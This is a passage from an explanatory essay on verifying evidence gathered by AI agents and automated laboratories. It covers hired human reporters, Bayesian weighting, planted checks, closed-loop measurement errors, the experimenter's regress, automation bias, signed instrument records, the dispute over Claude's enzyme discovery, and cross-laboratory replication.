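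By the end of May the site had more tasks, and YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, recorded what kinds of proof they asked for. Of 779 tasks, 48.5% required somebody to do something in the physical world, 37% asked for a photo as proof and 11% for proof of location. Two rival sites were almost empty. Another 31 tasks aside, the site's labels divided the requesters into people and agents or bots:

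| Required by the task | Agent or bot (72 tasks) | Human (676 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75% | 45% |
| Photo | 57% | 35% |
| Proof of location | 3% | 12% |

The labels are unreliable, and the 72 tasks came from only 20 names, so the differences may not hold up elsewhere. Still, over half of these tasks asked for a photo, and only two asked for proof of the worker's location. A worker could answer many of them with an old picture, or one of a different street, unless the requester had some check that the advertisement did not mention. The study does not show how often that happened, because it covers what requesters asked for and not what workers sent.

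### How much a report is worth

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a certain cellar has flooded. From the weather and the age of the building, it estimates the probability at 10%. It hires somebody who is right 95% of the time, whether the cellar is wet or dry, and she reports a flood. The agent should now update its estimate with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{flood} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{dry} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{flood})}{P(\text{dry})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{flood})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{dry})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.1$$

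Odds of 2.1 to 1 are a probability of only 68%, even though she is a reliable reporter. If she visited 1,000 cellars like this one, she would correctly report 95 of the 100 floods and wrongly report floods in 45 of the 900 dry cellars, so about a third of her flood reports would be false.

A second reporter who is equally reliable and visits independently multiplies the odds by 19 again, which brings the probability to 98%. If the second reporter never went and simply repeated what the first had said, the report adds nothing. Usually an agent won't know whether this has happened, and even a modest suspicion makes a difference:

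| Reports of a flood | Probability of a flood |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 68% |
| Two, independent | 98% |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 68% |
| Two, with a 20% chance that the second is a copy | 89% |
| One, from a pool in which one person in ten always reports a flood | 42% |

The last row shows how liars affect the value of everyone else's reports. A report's value depends on how likely the reporter would have been to say the same thing if it were false. A contractor who sells pumps and reports a flood in every cellar is right about all the flooded ones, but his report should leave the agent's estimate at 10%. Claudius's customers often had a similar incentive. Someone who wants a discount will claim to be entitled to it whether or not they are, so the claim carries almost no information, however confidently they make it.

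Published findings can repeat one another in the same way, since ten articles may all rest on one experiment. *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist* (2022) notes that programs can now mine the literature for the direction and robustness of discoveries, and that this work points to the importance of independent tests. Such a program needs to trace each report to its source before it multiplies any odds. Provenance records often show the source of instrument data, but people rarely write down who told them something.

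### Checking the reporters

The agent can test a reporter's reliability by comparing her reports with sensor readings. It could check a flood report against a humidity sensor in the cellar, or a photo of a sunny street against the record of a nearby weather station. This works best when the reporter cannot see the sensor's reading, since otherwise she can copy it. The method is limited by where the sensors are. If a good sensor were already in the cellar, the agent would have little need to send anyone, and a weather station two kilometres away can expose only crude mistakes. Anyone with ordinary software can change the time and place stored in a photo file, even though these look like sensor readings.

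Another way to check people's reports is to include questions to which the agent already knows the answer. With ten yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right. But a careful reporter who is right 95% of the time will fail that test 40% of the time. If the agent allows one mistake, 91% of these careful reporters will pass and 99% of guessers will still fail.

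Planted questions, whose answers are already known, detect carelessness better than dishonesty. A worker with a reason to lie about one cellar can answer truthfully about all the others and still get a perfect score. Workers may also recognise the planted questions and share the answers, or find the answers without leaving home. For example, an online street photograph may show the colour of a front door. Someone also has to establish the known answers beforehand, usually by going to look.

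Payment can reward accuracy when the truth comes out later. Suppose a reporter gives a probability *p* that the cellar has flooded, and receives

$$\$10 \times \big(1 - (x - p)^2\big)$$

where *x* is 1 if a later inspection finds a flood and 0 if it doesn't. A reporter who thinks a flood is 70% likely expects $7.90 if she says 70%, but only $7.00 if she claims to be certain and $7.50 if she says 50%. Her honest opinion always earns the most on average. But $10 will not keep her honest if the pump seller offers her $50, and the rule cannot work at all if nobody ever inspects the cellar.

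When the agent can't learn the truth, it might pay reporters for agreeing with each other. This rewards them for giving the answer everybody expects. If cellars are usually dry, two people can stay at home, both report "dry" and collect the money. If only one person goes to check and finds a wet cellar, that person won't be paid, because nobody else will have reported it.

Random inspections cost less than inspecting everything, but often still cost too much. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 a worker. If a visit costs the worker $15 in time and fares, an honest report leaves her with $10 and a fake one leaves her with $25. If the only penalty is losing the fee, the agent would have to catch more than 60% of fakes to make honesty pay better. If she would also lose future work worth $100, it would have to catch only a little more than 12%. A good reputation can therefore replace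 many inspections, but only if workers expect to be paid and hired again, and on RentAHuman they have had little reason to expect either.

Stricter proof requirements also burden honest workers. Nearly a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample asked workers for personally identifying information, and requests to reveal a location or use a private account expose them further. If an agent demands all of this for a $10 photograph, its most careful candidates may decline.

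### What people notice

Despite these problems, a person sent to read a thermometer can also notice other things in the room. People, not agents, traced faults to the shifted backlight in the droplet experiments and to the foam at Genentech, and the data had no column for either.

This advantage has limits. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% for people doing visual inspection in other fields, even though those inspectors knew what they were looking for. Jia's students were probably attentive, but they could not notice what happens at a pH they never tried. People are most likely to catch the unexpected when they handle the equipment themselves and have time to think about what they see, and a worker who types hundreds of forms a day does neither.

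People also deal with cases that their instructions do not cover. At the West African sites, a supervisor had to confirm each discrepancy between the typists before correcting it. Someone sent to photograph a shop that has moved across the road can photograph it there and explain the change. A program could follow a rule for this, but someone would have to write the rule beforehand, and it may not cover the next case, such as a shop that has split into two.

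People know things about a place that never reach a database. One of Claudius's customers pointed out that it was trying to sell Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. Claudius could not have found that fact in sales records or a web search, though a few weeks of poor sales might have been a clue. It did not change its plans. Local knowledge helps an agent only if the agent has a procedure for using it, and the agent will not receive that knowledge if its form has room only for a number. Adding an open question, such as whether anything looked different from usual, takes almost no effort. The answers are harder to score than a temperature and easier to invent, so the agent should treat them mainly as suggestions for what to measure next.

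## What it takes to verify a model built on these data

A model can reproduce every record it learned from and still be wrong about the world, because it has also learned the errors in those records. This is true whether robots or people supplied the data. To verify the model, a person or program has to compare its predictions with observations that were not used to build it, in a test that a wrong model would probably fail.

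### Fixing the prediction first

Suppose a model of cell-free protein synthesis predicts that a new mixture will yield 1.6 grams per litre. Before making the mixture, the laboratory should write down the prediction, how much error it will accept, how many wells it will measure and which readings it will exclude. Otherwise somebody could turn a disappointing yield into a success by dropping two low wells as outliers. Choosing the test afterwards causes a similar problem. If a useless model has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, and its builders could then choose that one.

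The event a model predicts can be in the past. Li points out that some sciences use a hypothesis to work out what traces the past should have left, rather than to make forecasts. A theory of ancient climate can predict what a sediment core will contain, even though the mud settled 10,000 years ago. The core is a fair test if neither the model nor its builders have had access to the core's contents. That is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on much of the published record.

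A common shortcut is to test the model on a fifth of the dataset held back from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples. But the held-back wells come from the same plates, reader and protein standard as the rest, so a good score shows only that the model can predict that reader's output. Li calls the amount by which a claim exceeds its evidence *epistemic debt*. A laboratory can remove it by collecting more evidence, or by weakening or narrowing the claim. Li also wants every result reported with the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support, which here would be a claim about the protein rather than the reader's output.

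### How a closed loop confirms its own mistake

Suppose that every mixture actually yields 1.0 gram per litre, but one ingredient glows faintly at the wavelength the reader measures, so each unit of it adds 0.1 to the apparent yield. The loop tries one, two and three units and gets 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. In the model fitted to these readings, the ingredient raises the yield, and the predicted yield at six units is 1.6. The laboratory registers the prediction, and the robot makes the mixture. The reader shows 1.6 and four replicates agree, although the true yield is still 1.0.

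The model has passed a test on new observations, with its prediction fixed in advance, even though the ingredient has no effect on the protein. More rounds would make matters worse, because a loop that searches for the highest reading will find anything that raises it, including faults in the measuring instrument. If the same program analyses every round, its mistakes will recur too.

A control that contains the ingredient but no DNA would expose the problem, because it should read zero but would read 0.6. So would a gel, which separates proteins by size before measuring them. A robot could run either test, but nothing in the loop's own results would indicate that either is needed. A laboratory could get around this with a fixed rule, such as requiring a record-breaking result to be confirmed by another physical method before the model learns from it.

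### The experimenter's regress

The most serious argument for human confirmation is that such rules cannot settle every case. The sociologist Harry Collins made it in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that two large aluminium cylinders, about 1,000 kilometres apart, had vibrated at the same moments, which he took as a sign of gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing.

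Either Weber's detectors or other groups' could have been at fault. A good detector registers gravitational waves if they are there. But nobody knew whether waves strong enough to register were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find out. Scientists in this position judge an instrument by whether its results are correct, but they need a good instrument to know which results are correct. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

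Calibration does not obviously break the circle. Weber's critics fed electrical pulses of known energy into their cylinders and detected them, but Weber could reply that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. In Collins's account, physicists ended the argument by judging one another's competence, reasoning and record as well as the experiments. Such judgments require a community whose members know each other's work.

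Collins had also followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser and knew things they had never written down. An AI system that learns from documents would have missed that knowledge.

A laboratory run by software alone seems to be in a worse position than Weber. If it uses its model to check its instrument and the instrument's readings to check its model, both could be wrong and it would have no colleagues to point this out.

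In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), the philosopher Allan Franklin disputed Collins's history and argued that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, regardless of who was making the case. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, but the two recordings used different time zones, so the signals were about four hours apart. His method had evidently found coincidences in unrelated data. Testing a method for this flaw requires no assumptions about gravitational waves, and a program could do it by shifting one recording by four hours and repeating the analysis.

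The regress is also less of a problem when everyone can recognise success. The laser builders could tell whether their laser worked by what the beam did to its target. Similarly, AutoDNA's storage test succeeded if the recovered file matched the original. The regress is most troublesome when an instrument is new, the phenomenon is in doubt and no second method exists. Few self-driving laboratories work under those conditions today, but a machine that made fundamental discoveries would have to.

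### Experiments that contradict the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, defend a different human role. They argue that AI models learn from past data and tend towards whatever those data make probable, while people can hold a belief that the data contradict, work out what would have to be true for it to hold, and run experiments to create the missing evidence. One of their examples is powered flight. A model trained on everything written about the subject by around 1900 would have had good grounds for a pessimistic forecast. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and tested solutions to each.

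The Wrights' work also shows why new measurements matter. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than the standard figures implied. They took their own measurements with gliders and a home-made wind tunnel, and concluded that a coefficient engineers had used since the eighteenth century was about 50% too high. Reading more of the literature would not have corrected the error, because later authors had copied the coefficient from earlier ones.

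The history also counts against people, since a human community passed on the wrong coefficient for more than a century. The argument is strongest against a model that only predicts text, and weaker against a machine like Adam, which proposed genes for which it had no direct evidence and then grew yeast to test its proposals. Some language models behave as Felin and Holweg would expect, such as those that chose the same kinds of experiment after Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results, but later models made some use of what they measured.

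Even if only people could come up with bold hypotheses, it wouldn't follow that people have to confirm them. A person's hypothesis still needs testing, and having a machine run the test doesn't make it weaker. Felin and Holweg give a reason to want people involved in deciding what to test.

### Human scientists depend on others too

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes how little any scientist checks in person. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. No one author could have done the whole experiment, and many could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a particular number, so they relied on each other's word. Hardwig concluded that this was rational, and that a physicist who refused to trust anyone would know less.

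Machines are therefore like people in relying on others' observations. Humanity as a whole also has no one outside it to confirm its findings, but its many laboratories have different instruments, teachers and rivalries, so they can catch some of each other's mistakes.

This reply leaves a difference between trusting a colleague and trusting an AI model. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that trust in a colleague rests on the colleague's character, which includes being truthful, competent, careful, and aware of what one doesn't know. Scientists build up evidence of these qualities over years, and a scientist who fakes data can lose their career. An AI model has a shorter record, and its developer may replace it within months. The new model may have different faults.

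Copies of a model also can't check each other's work as independently as human colleagues can. King imagines thousands of AI scientists working together on one problem, and warns that such systems could automate error. If they all ran on one model, a misreading from its training could appear in all of them. Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

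The community in this regress need not be human, but its members must be able to disagree for good reasons, because they have made different measurements or can notice different faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agreement in such a community takes work, because judging a result often requires expertise and groups start from different assumptions. Machines with separate instruments, different models and different owners could in principle form such a community. At present, though, people are the easiest checkers to find whose errors differ from a machine's.

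### When a person strengthens the check

A person in the chain helps if they would probably have rejected the claim had it been false. Suppose that half of a laboratory's new claims are true. The table uses invented but plausible pass rates:

| Check | Passes if the claim is true | Passes if it is false | Chance that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot and reader repeat the test | 95% | 80% | 54% |
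| Person approves the written report | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Person tests a fresh sample by another method | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Second robot tests a fresh sample by another method | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A false claim usually comes with a convincing report, so a person who only approves the report does almost nothing to help verify the claim. A person testing a fresh sample helps a great deal, as does a second robot.

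People who see a machine's answer first may also stop judging for themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These were trained specialists looking at the original images, so somebody who sees only a summary will probably do no better. Reviewers should therefore record their own opinion before they see the machine's.

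The projects in earlier sections used people in both ways. The biologists who purified Adam's proteins produced separate evidence. The technician who certified the layout of vials for La Agente Óptima also did so, on a smaller scale, because certifying the layout meant looking at the vials. But the researchers who launched the web study of mental imagery by hand did not make its findings more likely to be true.

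The three chemists who reviewed the Toronto dye provided a partial check. They could have caught a misread spectrum but not a contaminated bottle, because they had the same files as the agent. The hand re-analysis of A-Lab's diffraction patterns had the same limit. Making the Toronto dye by another route was a stronger test, because the result could have contradicted the files.

If a laboratory requires a signature only so that somebody is responsible for safety or ethics, the signature should not count as evidence for the result.

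### What a signed record can prove

Someone checking a data file remotely has to know that it came from the instrument and that nobody has changed it. The simplest tool is a log that nobody can edit unnoticed, because each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on.

A *digital signature* links a record to the device that signed it. The device uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. If someone later changes one reading in the file from 4.8 to 4.1, the check fails.

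A device's clock can be wrong, so the times it signs need extra checks. Before the measurement, the checker can send the device an unpredictable number to include in the record, which shows that the device signed the record after the number was sent. Afterwards, an outside service can sign the record's hash together with the time on its own clock, which shows that the record existed by then.

All this fails if somebody copies the private key, so manufacturers store it in a *secure chip* designed not to release it. Some chips can also report a hash of the software the device started with. This report, called *attestation*, can reveal that someone has replaced the instrument's program with one that invents readings. Such hardware can have faults. In 2025, Nikon suspended its photo authentication service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image that another camera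 had taken.

Even if everything works, a signature covers only the signal and its label, and doesn't show that the label matches the thing measured. The checker knows that a particular probe, running the approved software, recorded 4.1 °C between 10:00 and 10:01, but the probe may have been in the vaccine refrigerator or in a glass of cold water beside it. Similarly, a signed photograph of a flooded cellar may have been taken of a screen, and a signed spectrum labelled "mixture 12" may come from mixture 13.

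Laboratories can strengthen that connection by checking the identity of what they measure as well as the quantity. For some tests, they can mix a different harmless tracer into each sample, so that a swapped vial gives the wrong tracer signal. They can also put two probes of different makes in a refrigerator, where both should respond when someone opens the door. Someone with enough access could still defeat either method. King observes that nature, unlike people in business or politics, does not set out to deceive a scientist, so the purpose of signatures is to guard against deception by people and agents.

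### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, biologists disagreed about another kind of provenance, the source of an AI system's idea. The disagreement concerned *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in very large viruses that infect bacteria.

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". (CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, was also first noticed as a strange pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.) The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked for about 21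 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed these to 20.

One agent found a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside one of the enzymes. It counted them, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

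Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, gave a different account in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. He said he had come across the same enzymes in 2022 and that his group had studied them ever since, calling them "jumbotrons". They had found the associated RNA genes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published this, but had shared drafts and findings with Claude while using it for code and writing. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

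Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seemed to show Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. This evidence supports Mestre's claim to have been first, but it doesn't show that his data reached the model. Mestre said he could not demonstrate that it had, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description suggested.

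Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic sells Claude to scientists and expects to go public, and Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of these enzymes.

Part of the finding was already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described one such enzyme and a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports, and claimed only to have recognised the repeats and the system they belong to. If Mestre's dates are right, his group recognised the repeats first, though a reader of the published literature could not have known this.

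Claude could have found the repeats independently even if someone else had found them first, so judging the search's autonomy requires knowing what went into it. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA and recognised the repeats, and they identify signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about what happened during the session, but it can't rule out that something the model had learned earlier made it more likely to look there or to find the pattern interesting.

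The human contribution is just as hard to measure. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and supplied five examples, but did not publish their exact prompts, according to The Irish Times. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts can steer a search with a few well-chosen examples, even if they don't suggest the answer.

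Better records could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic could publish the prompts and the full transcripts, including those of agents that found nothing. An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts and distinctive phrases from them. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings. Success would show that the drafts weren't necessary, but failure would be ambiguous because an older model may be less capable.

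The origin of the idea also affects how far the two accounts support each other. If Claude found the repeats without Mestre's work, two groups recognised the same pattern independently, which makes it more likely to be real. If his drafts influenced Claude, their agreement is weaker evidence. Either way, both analysed the same 2022 recording of RNA from an infected microbe, so a fault in that experiment would have misled both. Business Today reports that Anthropic's first experiments also indicate that the repeats produce short RNAs. Another laboratory could test this with its own viruses without knowing who had the idea first.

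### Replication by other laboratories

When a second laboratory repeats an experiment, it changes many possible sources of error at once, including the staff, reagents, building and calibration standard. This also makes replication expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. It completed 50, from 23 papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). The project took eight years and cost about $2 million, or roughly $40,000 for each completed experiment. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to plan a repeat without further information.

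Robots could make experiments easier to repeat, because the file that controlled the first experiment can also control the second. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used King's robot Eve this way in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*. Software extracted statements about drugs and gene activity in breast cancer from more than 12,000 papers, and the researchers chose 74 to test. Two teams used Eve with two types of cancer cell. They found significant evidence that 43 of the results were repeatable within a team, but only 22 held up across teams or conditions. A laboratory that only repeats its own work can therefore miss many results that don't hold up elsewhere. Some of the statements that weren't reproduced may still be true, but only in the cells that the original researchers used.

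Repeating the experiment on an identical robot in another city, with the same supplier, protocol and analysis program, is a weaker check than it seems. In the example of the glowing ingredient, the second robot would reproduce the false yield exactly. The second laboratory should first follow the original procedure to see whether the reading recurs, and then use a different method of measurement to see whether the conclusion still holds.

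It also matters who reports the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes proteins that Claude designed to attach to 15 targets. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, and Anthropic reported success against 14 of the targets. Outside testing rules out some errors, such as a faulty instrument at Anthropic. But unless the laboratories publish their results, readers still depend on Anthropic for a complete account of them.

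Machines can now produce claims much faster than other laboratories can repeat them. A-Lab's campaign lasted 17 days, and the correction to its paper appeared more than two years after publication. Each manuscript from the web study of mental imagery cost $114 to produce, while repeating the study would cost about 40 times as much in payments to new participants alone.

Suppose a robotic laboratory makes 20 claims a week and outside laboratories can test two. After a year, 104 claims have been tested and 936 are still waiting. If an outsider picked the 104 at random and ten failed, the failure rate is probably between 5% and 17%. At those rates, about 50 to 160 of the untested claims would also fail, but nobody would know which ones. If the laboratory had picked the claims itself, the sample would be weak evidence about the rest.

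Random testing can show how far to trust a laboratory, but not whether to trust a particular claim. Claims that other work will depend on need their own replication, especially those that will be used to train another model. In the meantime, a database can mark each record as untested, repeated in the same laboratory, or repeated elsewhere by another method, so that a model's developers can give less-tested records less weight or leave them out. When a replication fails, developers can use provenance records to find later results that relied on the original, provided each of those results lists the data it used.
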